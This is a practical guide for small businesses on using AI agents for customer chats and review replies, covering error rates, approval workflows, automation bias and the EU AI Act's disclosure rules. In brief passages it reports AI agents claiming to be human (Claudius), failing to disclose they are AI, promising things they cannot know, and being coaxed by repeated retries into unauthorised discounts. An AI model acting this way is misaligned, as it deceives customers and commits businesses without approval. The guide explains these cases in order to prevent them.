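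Without an instruction to protect sensitive information, the agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Adding one led to more refusals but often made the agents worse at their legitimate tasks. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when a single message contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask follow-up questions. These models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at both protecting confidential information and completing tasks.

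The trade-off between protecting customers' information and helping them is likely to outlast the current benchmark scores. An agent needs to read a customer's order to tell her where her bouquet is. If it can read every order, it could also answer a caller who says, "I'm Mark's wife, where did he send the other flowers?" An instruction strict enough to prevent that may also stop the agent from helping a son track the flowers he sent to his mother.

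A permission that limits which orders the agent can see avoids much of this conflict. The shop's software can ask for an order number and the buyer's email address, and give the agent only the order that matches both. The agent then can't reveal Mark's other order, because it never receives that order. This won't protect a customer whose family can read her email, but it works with any model and doesn't make the agent worse at answering everyone else.

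### One error in a hundred

A small business might reasonably accept an agent that fails one task in twelve, provided that most of the failures are harmless. The errors that matter most are serious ones, such as a false safety claim, a leaked address or a large refund that nobody approved. Suppose these occur in 1% of conversations. The chance of at least one in 350 conversations is:

1 − 0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.97

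A shop that answers forty enquiries a week will take about nine weeks to reach 350 conversations. Gordon House, the London surgery that dropped its AI receptionist, would have reached that number in a day.

| Serious errors per conversation | Expected number in 350 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.035 | 3% |

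An agent would need to make fewer than one serious error in 500 conversations to have an even chance of getting through those nine weeks without one. A benchmark with 115 shop tasks can't measure a rate that low unless researchers run each task many times, and even then the measured rate would apply only to those tasks.

The owner's own experience also provides only limited evidence. If she reads 350 conversations and finds no serious error, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.9%. At forty enquiries a week, a rate just under that would still produce a serious error about every three weeks.

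These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors often come in groups, because one outdated price list will mislead every customer who asks about those prices. The shop may then go longer without an error, but the next one will affect many people before anyone notices.

A better model can reduce the number of errors, but the owner has more control over how much each one costs. At a 1% error rate, an agent that can refund up to £20 will make three or four serious mistakes in nine weeks, and wrong refunds would cost at most about £80. If the agent can quote for weddings, a single mistake could cost more than it earns her in a year. Its benchmark score would be the same for both jobs, so she can't use the score to decide which to give it.

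### What simulated customers leave out

Simulated customers have no real losses behind their complaints. Mei Davis's sadness, for example, comes from one phrase in her brief. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared real people with simulated customers on the same 165 tau-bench tasks and measured differences in how they communicated and gave information. Such differences could distort an agent's score. Real customers interrupt, leave out the order number, send a photograph instead of an explanation, or change their minds halfway through.

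Some tests also end too soon to show how an agent handles a persistent customer. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), which used tau²-bench to evaluate a training method, capped each conversation at 30 turns. That's enough for most enquiries, but a customer who spends an hour flattering a chatbot may go well beyond it.

Private conversations are also the wrong test for public replies. None of the tau-bench tasks involves answering a one-star review, where a reply can satisfy the reviewer and still reveal that she was a patient. A database check would not detect this because the reply doesn't change the database. A high score is therefore little evidence that an agent will handle reviews well. The owner's main safeguard is still to read the replies, though she may not catch every problem.

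Small-business records are another difficulty. Tau-bench uses customer briefs that were rewritten until only one outcome was correct, and each shop task was tested more than forty times to find ambiguities. Its policies are also simpler than real ones. A florist may have half her orders in a web shop, the rest in a notebook, and a cancellation policy that she waives for regulars. There may be no correct answer for the agent to find. An agent that scores 92% on tidy records could do much worse there, while a careful human assistant would ask the florist.

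Finally, the benchmark starts every attempt with a customer who has learned nothing from the last one, whereas real customers can try again. If a certain way of asking gets an unauthorised discount one time in ten, a customer who opens eight new chats has a 57% chance of getting it at least once, since the chance that all eight fail is the 43% calculated above. He can then reuse the conversation that worked or post it on a forum, so that others need fewer attempts. Claudius's customers did something similar when they used one another's discounts to bargain.

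When the owner finds a conversation in which a customer got something he should not have, she should copy his messages into several new chats and see how often they work again. After changing the prompt or the settings, she should repeat the test with the same messages and then with different wording. If the method still works even once, she should no longer let the agent decide whether to grant that kind of request.

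## Which replies need the owner's approval: review-reply tools

Review replies are a good test of how much an owner should approve because they are public and most are harmless thank-you notes, but a few could cost the business thousands of pounds. Vendors of reply tools must decide which drafts the software posts and which wait for the owner. Google, where many small firms collect most of their reviews, also began drafting replies in 2026.

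### Google's own drafts

A Google Business Profile is the free listing that shows a firm's hours, photos and reviews on Google Search and Maps. In March 2026, some owners found a new option in its dashboard, "Reply to reviews with AI". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Reply To Reviews With AI* (2026) reports that when one user, Chandan Mishra, tried it, the tool picked an old one-star review and wrote a decent reply, but didn't offer to answer the other reviews still waiting. That was an odd place to start, because other vendors' tools usually hold back replies to one-star reviews.

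The owner still has to post the reply, because the AI only suggests wording for her to review and submit, according to Whitespark's *New*, a newsletter on local search. DesignRush's *Google Tests AI Review Responses as 97% of Consumers Rely on Reviews* notes that she can also edit the wording first.

Reports disagree about bulk replies. Location3's *Google's New AI-Powered Review Response Feature* repeats a trade press report that some testers could start AI replies in bulk, and that accounts differed on whether a person still had to review them. Map Observer's *Google Business Profile AI Review Responses* (2026) said in late September that the tool had no bulk option and that the owner had to review each suggestion. Google may have tested different versions on different accounts. Map Observer is also a weak source, since its article is marked "last updated" two years before the trial began.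 An owner who sees a bulk button should first try it on two harmless reviews.

In June, *Save time and grow your business with new Gemini tools* (Sivaji, 2026) announced that owners could also connect their profile to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and ask it to help answer their latest review. According to PPC Land's *Google Business Profile in Gemini now works for multi location accounts* (2026), Google told small businesses in its August newsletter that Gemini only produces drafts and suggestions, and that nothing goes out without the owner's sign-off. This makes Gemini a draft-mode tool, but a Google help page says it can also delete replies, change opening hours and publish posts, so an owner should read what she is confirming.

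Map Observer reported that the dashboard option was still a limited trial in September. The Gemini connection is more widely available. It excluded the UK and the European Economic Area at launch, but *Google Gemini Business Profile Tools Are Coming To Workspace* (Southern, 2026) reported in November that Google's help page no longer listed any regional limits. Google is now extending the connection to Workspace, its paid accounts for businesses, although *Google Business Profile dans Gemini arrive sur Workspace* (Position Zéro, 2026) found that the French help page still excluded those accounts.

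### How Google screens replies

Google checks every reply against its content policies, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Google's *Manage customer reviews* says this usually takes up to 10 minutes but can take 30 days. The reply then appears under the business's name, and the reviewer gets a notification. In April 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Review Replies Are Now Moderated (ReviewReplyState)* reported a new field that lets vendors' software check whether a reply is pending, approved or rejected. Google's *REST Resource* lists possible reasons for rejection, including harassment, misinformation, personal information and repetitive text.

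This screening does not replace the owner's approval. Google cannot know whether she can afford the refund that a reply promises. Google's definition of personal information includes medical records, but the HIPAA Journal's study found thousands of replies on Google that confirmed someone was a patient.

Google's filter also blocks some harmless replies. In *Google's review reply rejection filter*, GMBapi.com analysed 12,752 rejected replies from its customers' data. About 93% of them answered five-star reviews, and 67% contained phrases that the company considers typical of AI, such as "thrilled to hear" and "your kind words". One account had posted "Thank you!" under more than 100 reviews in a row, and Google rejected every one. Google also rejected replies that addressed a Dutch reviewer by his first name, Dick.

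These figures don't show how likely a rejection is, because GMBapi.com did not say how many replies Google accepted. Most of the rejected replies may answer five-star reviews only because businesses get so many of them. Businesses also thanked customers for their kind words long before they used AI. The repeated "Thank you!" is a more convincing example, because Google's rules forbid repetitive text.

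The safest reply for a clinic is one bland sentence that confirms nothing, but under that rule Google may reject the sentence as repetitive if the clinic posts it under every review. The owner could write eight or ten bland versions for the agent to rotate, or leave most five-star reviews unanswered.

GMBapi.com also says that the owner isn't told when a reply is rejected, and that the reply looks as if it went out. But Google's help page says Google will ask her to edit a rejected reply. Perhaps she sees that request only for replies she typed on Google, not for those a vendor's software sent. Either way, she should check the public listing and not rely on the word "posted" in the vendor's dashboard.

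### Three ways to divide the work

In Durable's *Manage Google reviews with the AI Agent*, the agent drafts a reply to every review and posts it only after the owner clicks "Approve". The owner can also decline the draft or tell the agent how to rewrite it, such as by making it more formal.

Vendasta's *AI Review Responses vs. Manual* (2026) describes posting replies automatically based on a review's star rating. The owner decides which ratings the agent may answer on its own, how long it waits before posting, and which replies need approval. The agent holds sensitive or negative reviews for a person.

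StarReply's review queue has three settings: manual, copilot and autopilot. On autopilot, the agent answers reviews of three to five stars by itself. At every setting, it does not post replies to reviews of two stars or fewer, or to any review it classifies as a safety issue, a billing dispute or a suspected fake. It also holds any review it is unsure about.

| Product | What the agent posts unread | What always waits for a person | Delay before posting |
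|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | Nothing | Every reply | None described |
| Vendasta | Replies to the ratings the owner selects | Sensitive or negative reviews | Set by the owner |
| StarReply on autopilot | Replies to three to five stars | Two stars or fewer, safety, billing, suspected fakes, unclear reviews | 30 seconds after approval |

The fixed refusals are the best idea of the three. An owner who is behind with her reviews in December will be tempted to let the agent answer all of them, but StarReply doesn't allow it. The check on star ratings is certain, but the check for safety issues depends on a language model's reading of the review. If a customer gives a restaurant five stars and mentions that her son's lips swelled up after dessert, the reply waits for the owner only if the model identifies an allergic reaction.

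Star ratings are also a poor guide to what the reply will contain. Vendasta's guide says that replies to five-star reviews can post automatically, and its sample reply to one publicly commits the business to free work: if the customer's air conditioning starts to play up, "the diagnostic visit is on us". An owner might be happy to offer this to one customer, but an agent that copied the pattern could offer it to every customer who left five stars.

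StarReply's demonstration, which uses an imaginary dental practice, has the same weakness with privacy. The posted reply to a positive review from "Tom B." thanks him and says that a same-day slot for a chipped tooth is what the branch is there for. A real American dentist who posted that would confirm both the visit and the treatment, a kind of disclosure that HIPAA restricts. The refusal rule did not stop the reply because the review was positive.

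Holding a draft for approval also does not make it safe to approve. In the same demonstration, a patient complains about a long wait and a bill for a cleaning he didn't have. The draft says that the branch manager "has the details and will reach out today", which the agent can't know. If the owner approves it at 11 p.m. because it sounds polite, the promise will be broken by midnight. Before approving the draft, she should either tell the manager or delete the sentence.

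### Whether replying helps

The best-known evidence on whether replying to reviews is worth an owner's effort comes from Proserpio and Zervas (2017), in *Online Reputation Management*. They compared Texas hotels' ratings on TripAdvisor, where many managers replied to reviews, with the same hotels' ratings on Expedia, where managers rarely did. After a hotel began replying, its TripAdvisor rating rose by about 0.12 stars and it received about 12% more reviews. Negative reviews became less common but longer. They favour the explanation that guests with a trivial complaint are less willing to post it when they expect the manager to answer.

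Comparing the two sites is a sensible way to rule out other explanations, such as a new carpet, which should have improved ratings on both. But Chevalier, Dover and Mayzlin (2018), in *Channels of Impact*, also studied hotels and found that replies encouraged negative reviews in particular. They suggest that managers tend to answer complaints, so guests learn that complaining gets attention. The effect of replying may therefore depend on which reviews a business answers and how. Both papers predate AI-written replies. If guests with trivial complaints hold back because a manager will read their review, replies obviously written by software might not deter them.

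Surveys suggest that customers like replies but dislike formulaic ones. DesignRush cites a BrightLocal survey in which 80% of consumers favoured businesses that respond to reviews and nearly half were put off by generic replies. Vendasta reports that in a blind test by BrightLocal, 58% preferred ChatGPT's reply to a real owner's. BrightLocal and Vendasta both sell review tools, and people may not choose businesses the way they say they do in surveys. Still, it is plausible that customers would prefer a good AI draft to a reply that a tired owner types on her phone.

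Readers may think less of a text once they know AI wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested this with personal messages in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but the effect shrank when recipients learned that AI had written them. A reviewer with a serious complaint is likely to care most about who wrote the reply, which is another reason for the owner to answer complaints herself.

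Together, this evidence supports replying to complaints and to detailed reviews. It gives an owner little reason to post 250 thank-you notes a month.

### Sorting actions by autonomy and risk

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and computers in the control of remote undersea vehicles. At level 5 of a later version, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, as in a review-reply tool's draft mode. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, as when a tool posts after a delay unless the owner objects. At level 7, it acts and then reports what it did, as in auto-posting with a notification.

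*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An owner who turns on auto-posting often thinks she is an approver because she could read the replies, but she is an observer if they go out before she sees them.

Neither scale shows which level suits which action, so an owner also needs a measure of risk. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends rating each tool that an agent can use as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads information or also changes it, whether the action is reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The software can then stop for a check before a high-risk action. This works well for refunds, but a review reply uses the same tool whether it thanks a customer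 or accuses her of theft, so an owner also has to consider what the reply says.

Official guidance leaves businesses to decide which replies need the owner's approval. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published advice on AI agents in 2026. It holds a business responsible for its agent much as for an employee, even if another company supplied the software, and expects the business to monitor the agent and fix problems quickly. Since April 2025, the CMA has not needed to go to court to fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. It is unlikely to start with small businesses such as florists, but they have the same duties.

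A small firm can sort most of the actions it might give an agent by asking whether the owner can undo the action, whether it is public, whether it commits money, and whether it involves legal or personal matters.

| Action | Can she undo it? | Public? | Commits money? | Legal or personal? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where to park | Yes | No | No | No | Agent |
| Book a standard appointment | Usually | No | A little | No | Agent |
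| Thank a happy customer in approved wording | Mostly | Yes | No | No, outside health care | Agent |
| Refund up to £20 | Rarely | No | Yes, with a cap | No | Agent, within the cap |
| Change the opening hours on Google | Yes | Yes | No | No | Owner, unless they come from her calendar |
| Answer a complaint about slow service | Partly | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Owner approves |
| Quote for a wedding | Not once the customer accepts | No | Yes | No | Owner approves |
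| Answer a review that alleges an injury | Partly | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Owner writes it |

A single "yes" under money or legal matters is enough to require the owner's approval, whatever the other answers are, unless a cap or approved wording removes the risk. A reply doesn't need approval just because it is public, since a public thank-you note will at worst look dull.

The owner should be careful with the first question, because deleting a reply on Google doesn't fully undo it. She can remove it in seconds, but Google has already notified the reviewer, who may have taken a screenshot. Deleting still limits the damage, and Dr. Igbinadolor's practice would have had a much better case if it had deleted its reply. She should save a copy before deleting a reply, in case the reviewer later complains about what it said.

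One programmer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar distinction. He lets a coding agent work without asking him, but when it reviews another team's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out.

### Whether approval catches mistakes

Approval protects a business only if the owner reads the draft carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when other evidence contradicts it, is a good reason to doubt that she will. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), some volunteers on a simulated flight task had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, they missed it far more often than volunteers who had only the instruments.

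A well-written draft probably has the same effect. An owner who writes her own reply has to recall what happened. If she gets a fluent draft instead, she is likely to check its tone and forget to check facts, such as whether Friday's delivery was late.

Mistakes are also harder to find when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An owner could therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes made by a more accurate agent, although fewer mistakes would normally get through overall.

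Approval fatigue makes this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests.

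That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14* reports that people stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

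Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was using them to justify asking its users for approval less often. Review replies are also easier to judge than computer commands. A restaurant owner knows her menu and can see at once that a reply is rude, so she should do much better than 13.6%. But her performance would probably still decline over a session, because reading dozens of thank-you notes is dull too.

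Hyrax reports that the same users who approved nearly every request rejected 39% of the agent's plans, or outlines of what it would do. People seem to engage when a question needs a decision, so the owner's tool should ask her fewer and better questions. "Do you want to offer this customer a refund?" will get more thought than an "Approve" button under a finished reply. If the software can highlight every name, price, date and promise in a draft, she will also know where to look.

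An automatic checker can help enforce rules that are easy to state, such as not mentioning prices or health details. It should run before the owner reads the draft, so she can focus on what software can't check, such as whether the manager has really called the customer.

Approval also delays replies, but for reviews the delay matters less than vendors imply. In BrightLocal's 2026 survey of 1,002 American adults, again as Vendasta reports it, 81% expected a reply within a week and only 19% on the same day. A customer waiting in a chat, by contrast, will leave after a few minutes. An owner can therefore approve review replies twice a week, even if she has to let the agent answer chats alone. But she needs to see reviews about injuries or threats at once, even if the reply can wait.

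### Three hundred replies a month

Suppose an owner's four restaurants get a total of 300 reviews a month, and her agent drafts a reply to each. Fifty of the drafts are risky because the review is negative or mentions health, money, the law or a member of staff. The other 250 are routine. The agent makes a serious mistake in six of the risky drafts and two of the routine ones. The owner takes two minutes to check a risky draft, because she may have to look up what happened, and half a minute to check a routine one.

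If she approves everything, she spends:

(50 × 2) + (250 × 0.5) = 225 minutes

If she approves only the risky replies, she spends 100 minutes. How many mistakes she misses depends on how well she reads. An attentive owner might catch 80%. A tired one might do no better than the people in Anthropic's test, who caught about 17% early on and 5% after 50 requests. If she reads the whole month's drafts in one sitting, with the risky ones scattered among the rest, the results are:

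| What she approves | Minutes a month | Mistakes missed if attentive | Mistakes missed if tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 225 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Risky replies only | 100 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | 8 |

An attentive owner misses the fewest mistakes if she reads every draft, but a tired owner does slightly better if she reads fewer, because she sees all the risky ones while she is still fresh. The difference comes from a test on a different task, but it means reading more drafts does not always make a business safer.

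An attentive owner gains much more from reading the risky drafts than the routine ones. She spends 100 minutes on the risky drafts and catches 4.8 mistakes, about 21 minutes per mistake. She spends 125 minutes on the routine drafts and catches 1.6, about 78 minutes per mistake. If two minutes of her time are worth £1, reading every routine draft is worthwhile only if a mistake in one would cost the business more than about £39 on average. Calling Maria "Marie" would cost a restaurant far less than that. But one careless thank-you note could lead to a five-figure penalty for an American clinic, so none of its replies are really routine, and reading them all is clearly worth it.

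The example assumes that the software sorts reviews perfectly. If it labels one risky review in ten as routine, the attentive owner misses about 3.7 mistakes instead of 3.2. This is tolerable, but a sorter that uses only star ratings would probably do worse, since it would miss every problem mentioned in a highly rated review.

She could also spread the drafts over the month. Three hundred a month is ten a day, which would take her seven or eight minutes, and she would never reach a fiftieth draft in one sitting. If she can't manage that, she could stop answering routine reviews. She would then spend 100 minutes a month and miss only 1.2 mistakes, fewer than in any row of the table, but a few customers who would have liked a thank-you wouldn't get one.

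Most small firms get far fewer reviews than this. A florist with 15 reviews a month could approve every reply in about 11 minutes, so she has no good reason to turn on auto-posting.

An owner can test how well she catches errors in draft replies. She can ask an employee to copy thirty old drafts into a document, put a wrong price or a private detail into five of them, and give her the document to check. If she finds only two of the five, she should shorten her review sessions or hand the checking to someone else.

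### Sampling, delays, logs and an off switch

If the restaurant owner lets the agent post routine replies alone, she should still read some of them afterwards. Suppose she picks 25 of the 250 at random each month. With two mistakes among them, she has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a rare slip, though over a year her chance of seeing at least one rises to about 92%. It works very well for finding a fault that repeats. If an outdated document puts the wrong opening hours into one reply in five, a sample of 25 will almost certainly include at least one of those errors. She should choose the sample at random, because the newest replies may all come from one quiet day.

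A delay gives her a chance to stop a reply before it is posted. StarReply's 30-second delay gives her time to take back a mistaken click, but not to notice that a reply names the wrong branch. A delay of a day would do little harm, given how long customers are prepared to wait. However, delayed replies are posted even if she does nothing, so if she is in hospital for a week, every waiting reply goes out unread. Delayed posting is reasonable for thank-you notes, but a risky draft should stay in the queue until somebody approves it.

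Google's screening can add a delay that the owner doesn't control. A reply that says "we'll call you today" will be wrong if Google publishes it three weeks later, so replies shouldn't include words such as "today" and "this weekend".

The log should keep the review, the agent's draft, any edits, the final text, and who approved it and when, so that the owner can reconstruct what happened. Durable shows a history of posted replies, and Vendasta says its app records every action. But the owner should keep her own copy of any exchange that might lead to a dispute. Google's *Business Profile APIs policies* allow vendors to store Google content for no more than 30 days, so a vendor may not be able to produce the original text of a review that the customer has since changed.

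The same policies forbid vendors from automating replies without the user's specific and express consent. A separate Google page says verbal consent is not enough. An owner who finds replies she never agreed to can therefore complain to Google as well as to the vendor.

Vendors must also give the owner a quick and easy way to stop. But once she says she is leaving, they have seven business days to let her take back sole control of her profile, which is far too long if the agent is insulting customers. She should learn in advance how to remove the vendor's access herself from her Google account. For Gemini, the switch is in its settings for connected apps.

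The owner should test the agent's off switch on a quiet day, while one harmless reply is waiting to go out. If the reply still appears, the switch stops new drafts but does not clear the queue. Turning the agent off also leaves its earlier replies on Google, so after a serious mistake she will need the log to find them.

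## Telling people they are dealing with AI: the EU rule

When a business owner lets her agent send replies that nobody has read, customers in the European Union usually have a right to know that AI wrote them. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires companies that supply AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting with AI. Other paragraphs require hidden marks in AI-generated content and visible labels on some published texts.

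Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, when the Commission had approved only a draft. The cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready, and the guidelines were to apply only once adopted. By early November, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered the text in 23 languages. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) records the guidelines' publication in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 November. The Commission has therefore almost certainly adopted them, but anyone relying on the exact wording of the July draft should check it against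 the published version.

The guidelines do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may disagree with the Commission.

### The four conditions

The duty to inform people applies when all four of these conditions are met:

1. **The software is an AI system.** An out-of-office email or a rule-based quick answer is not. A shop whose WhatsApp account sends everyone "We're closed until 9" doesn't need a notice.
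2. **Its designers intended a two-way exchange.** A person can give the software some input and get a response that fits it. One question and one answer are enough. The agent may also write first, for example to remind a customer of an appointment, if it can deal with her reply.
3. **It communicates directly.** If an employee uses AI to help her write a message and then sends it herself, the customer is dealing with the employee.
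4. **The other party is a natural person**, meaning a human being. A buyer who orders flowers for a hotel chain is still a natural person. If the hotel's software orders from the florist's software and nobody is meant to read the messages, neither program needs to identify itself.

An agent that answers customers by itself easily meets all four conditions. The third causes the most difficulty because many small firms mix the agent's replies with their own. The European Commission warns businesses not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty to disclose AI. In a mixed service, customers need a notice for AI-generated replies unless people properly reviewed and sent those replies and were the ones mainly dealing with the customer.

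### The exception for obvious cases

No notice is needed if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. An owner might think her website chatbot is exempt because its picture is a cartoon robot and it answers within a second at 3 a.m.

The European Commission reads the exception much more narrowly. It applies the exception only where an average user would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI, and never to systems open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Its examples of obvious AI are a code-review tool for professional developers and the computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game. It says helpdesk chatbots need a notice, because customers may think a human wrote the replies.

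The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one. Similarly, the Hamm court would not assume that customers know chatbots make mistakes.

This reading may be too strict. The Act makes an exception when an average person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, and a court might decide that a cartoon robot called FlowerBot meets that test. But the provider would have to prove it, and a one-line notice is easy to add, so few businesses have a good reason to rely on the exception.

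### What the notice should say

The Act does not prescribe any wording. The guidelines give examples of good and bad notices, which a florist's agent could follow like this:

| Notice | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi, I'm Daisy, your assistant." | No | An assistant could be a person. |
| "Services on this website use AI." | No | It does not identify this conversation. |
| "This chat uses LLMs." | No | It names a technology that many customers don't know. |
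| A clause in the terms and conditions | No | Few customers will read it. |
| A tone at the start of a phone call | No | Callers may not know what it means. |
| "I'm Daisy, the AI agent for Rosa's Flowers." | Yes | It says what Daisy is and whom it acts for. |

The customer must get the notice no later than the first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission thinks reminders are probably necessary in riskier situations. It mentions health advice, conversations with vulnerable people and, most importantly for shops, complaint handling. An agent handling a complaint about a wilted bouquet should therefore repeat that it is AI, especially in a long conversation.

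The agent must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks whether it is human or seems unsure. An owner should test this, and keep a fixed AI label beside the chat box in case the agent claims to be a person, as Claudius did in Anthropic's trial shop.

The last row of the table includes the shop's name because the Commission expects an agent to disclose whom it acts for as well as that it is AI. This applies to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things, so that people know who authorised the agent and who is responsible for the consequences. Quinn, the agent at BMW Toronto, texted in the dealership's name but never disclosed that it was AI, so it would have met only half the standard.

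Article 50 itself requires only the notice about AI, so a court might not enforce a duty to say which business the agent speaks for. This makes little difference in a shop's own chat window, which already shows the shop's name. It matters more when one answering service uses the same agent to take calls for a plumber and an electrician.

The shop's name also adds to the agent's apparent authority, so the owner may want to state the agent's limits in the same notice: "I can take your order, but only Rosa can agree to a refund."

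### Who has to provide the notice

The duty falls on the *provider*, the person or company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or starts using it under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. It doesn't need technical control over the system, as long as it decides what to use the system for and how.

A florist who rents a finished agent is normally a deployer, and the vendor is the provider. The vendor has to build in the notice and make sure that it keeps working. The florist has no duty of her own under the first paragraph of Article 50, but she can become a provider in several ways:

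- She builds an agent and uses it under her shop's name.
- She pays somebody else to build one for her. Aesthetify said that another company had developed its chatbot on its behalf, so a clinic that did the same today would probably be the provider.
- She modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and then uses it under her own name.

It is less clear whether rebranding alone makes a business the provider. Many vendors let the owner choose the agent's name and add her logo. In the European Commission's example, a company becomes a provider after both modifying a system and putting its own name on it. A separate article of the Act makes a company a provider if it merely puts its name on somebody else's *high-risk* system, but an ordinary shop agent is not high-risk. So if a shop owner rents an agent and calls it Daisy, the vendor probably remains the provider. A web designer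 who sells a vendor's agent to local shops under his own brand is more likely to count as a provider, because he supplies it to others in his own name.

The same probably applies to writing a prompt or uploading a list of opening hours, because the owner is using the product as the vendor intended and neither step retrains the model. But the Commission does not discuss these cases directly, so an owner should ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it accepts the role of provider.

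The Act applies to providers outside the EU, including British and American firms, if people use their system's output in the EU, though incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough by itself. A Belfast florist who built her own agent and delivers to Dublin should follow the rule, but a café in Leeds whose home-made agent once answers a question from a tourist in Spain probably doesn't need to.

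An owner who is only a deployer should still open the chat and call the number as a customer would, to check that the notice appears. The EU's ban on misleading commercial practices applies alongside Article 50 and covers her directly. If she hides the vendor's notice or instructs the agent to say it is human, she could violate that ban even though the vendor is the provider.

### Five kinds of message

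| Message | Notice needed? | Practical form |
|---|---|---|
| Website chat | Yes | First message, plus a label that stays visible |
| Phone call answered by an agent | Yes | Spoken sentence at the start |
| Direct message sent by an agent | Yes | Label on the agent's messages |
| Review reply posted unread | Probably | Signature under the reply |
| Review reply the owner has checked and posted | Probably not | None |

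**Website chat** is the simplest case. The European Commission recommends placing the notice near the box where the customer types, in plain language.

**On the phone**, the agent should say that it is AI before it asks the caller anything. The Commission also suggests reminders in longer calls, particularly after an interruption. If the agent tries to transfer a caller to the owner and nobody picks up, it should say again that it is AI when it returns to the line, because the caller may think the owner has answered.

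**Direct messages** are harder because a WhatsApp conversation can last for months. The florist may answer a customer herself in May, and the agent may answer the same customer in October. The guidelines require at least one notice at the start of each interactive session but do not define when a session begins in such a conversation. Labelling every message from the agent removes the need to decide, and also shows the customer which promises came from the owner. For email, the Commission's example is an AI label at the top, which would have suited the support emails that Cursor's agent signed as "Sam".

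**An auto-posted reply to a review** is the most uncertain of the five, and none of the examples in the guidelines covers it. There are reasonable arguments that it needs no notice:

- A reviewer writes mainly for other customers and may not expect an answer, so it is a stretch to call the exchange a conversation.
- The Commission says that direct interaction typically happens in real time or close to it, while Google can take up to 30 days to publish a reply.

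The arguments for requiring a notice seem stronger. The agent reads what the reviewer wrote and answers it with no person in between, and a single exchange is enough to count as an interaction. The Commission lists bots on social networks among the systems that need a notice. Its email example also weakens the argument about timing, since people often read an email days after it arrives.

Even if the reviewer is entitled to a notice, people who read the reply later may not be, because they have not interacted with the agent. In practice, both will see a signature on the reply, such as "Posted by the AI agent for Rosa's Flowers". An owner who adds one should check that her replies still appear, because Google's rules forbid repetitive text.

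A reply that the owner approved needs no AI notice if she properly reviewed it and sent it as the person dealing with the customer. It is hard to decide what counts as proper review.

### What counts as human review

The fullest explanation of human review comes from a different part of Article 50, which covers text that a business publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. The *deployer* must label such text if AI generated or manipulated it, so this duty can fall on a shop that rents its software.

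Most of what a small business publishes is outside this rule. Private messages are exempt because they are not published, and short texts with no real facts or opinions are exempt because they do not inform the public. The European Commission also excludes advertisements and product descriptions, unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A florist's post about this week's tulips needs no label, but if a butcher published an AI-written article about a local outbreak of food poisoning, the article would need one.

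A restaurant's reply to a customer who says the chicken made her ill falls between the two. The Commission's list of public-interest subjects includes public health and consumer safety, and local matters can count, but one customer's meal hardly concerns society at large. The reply might count as a public-interest matter if several people fell ill and it explained the cause to everyone else.

A text on these subjects needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The public should be able to easily find the name and contact details of whoever holds that responsibility.

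The Commission sets a fairly high standard for the review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. None of these is enough:

- correcting the spelling and grammar
- having another AI system check the text
- having a written editorial policy that nobody applied to this text
- approving the text quickly without engaging with what it says.

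The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the person has approved the text. If a tool rewrites an approved article to shorten it, the earlier review may no longer count, so the owner should approve the final version.

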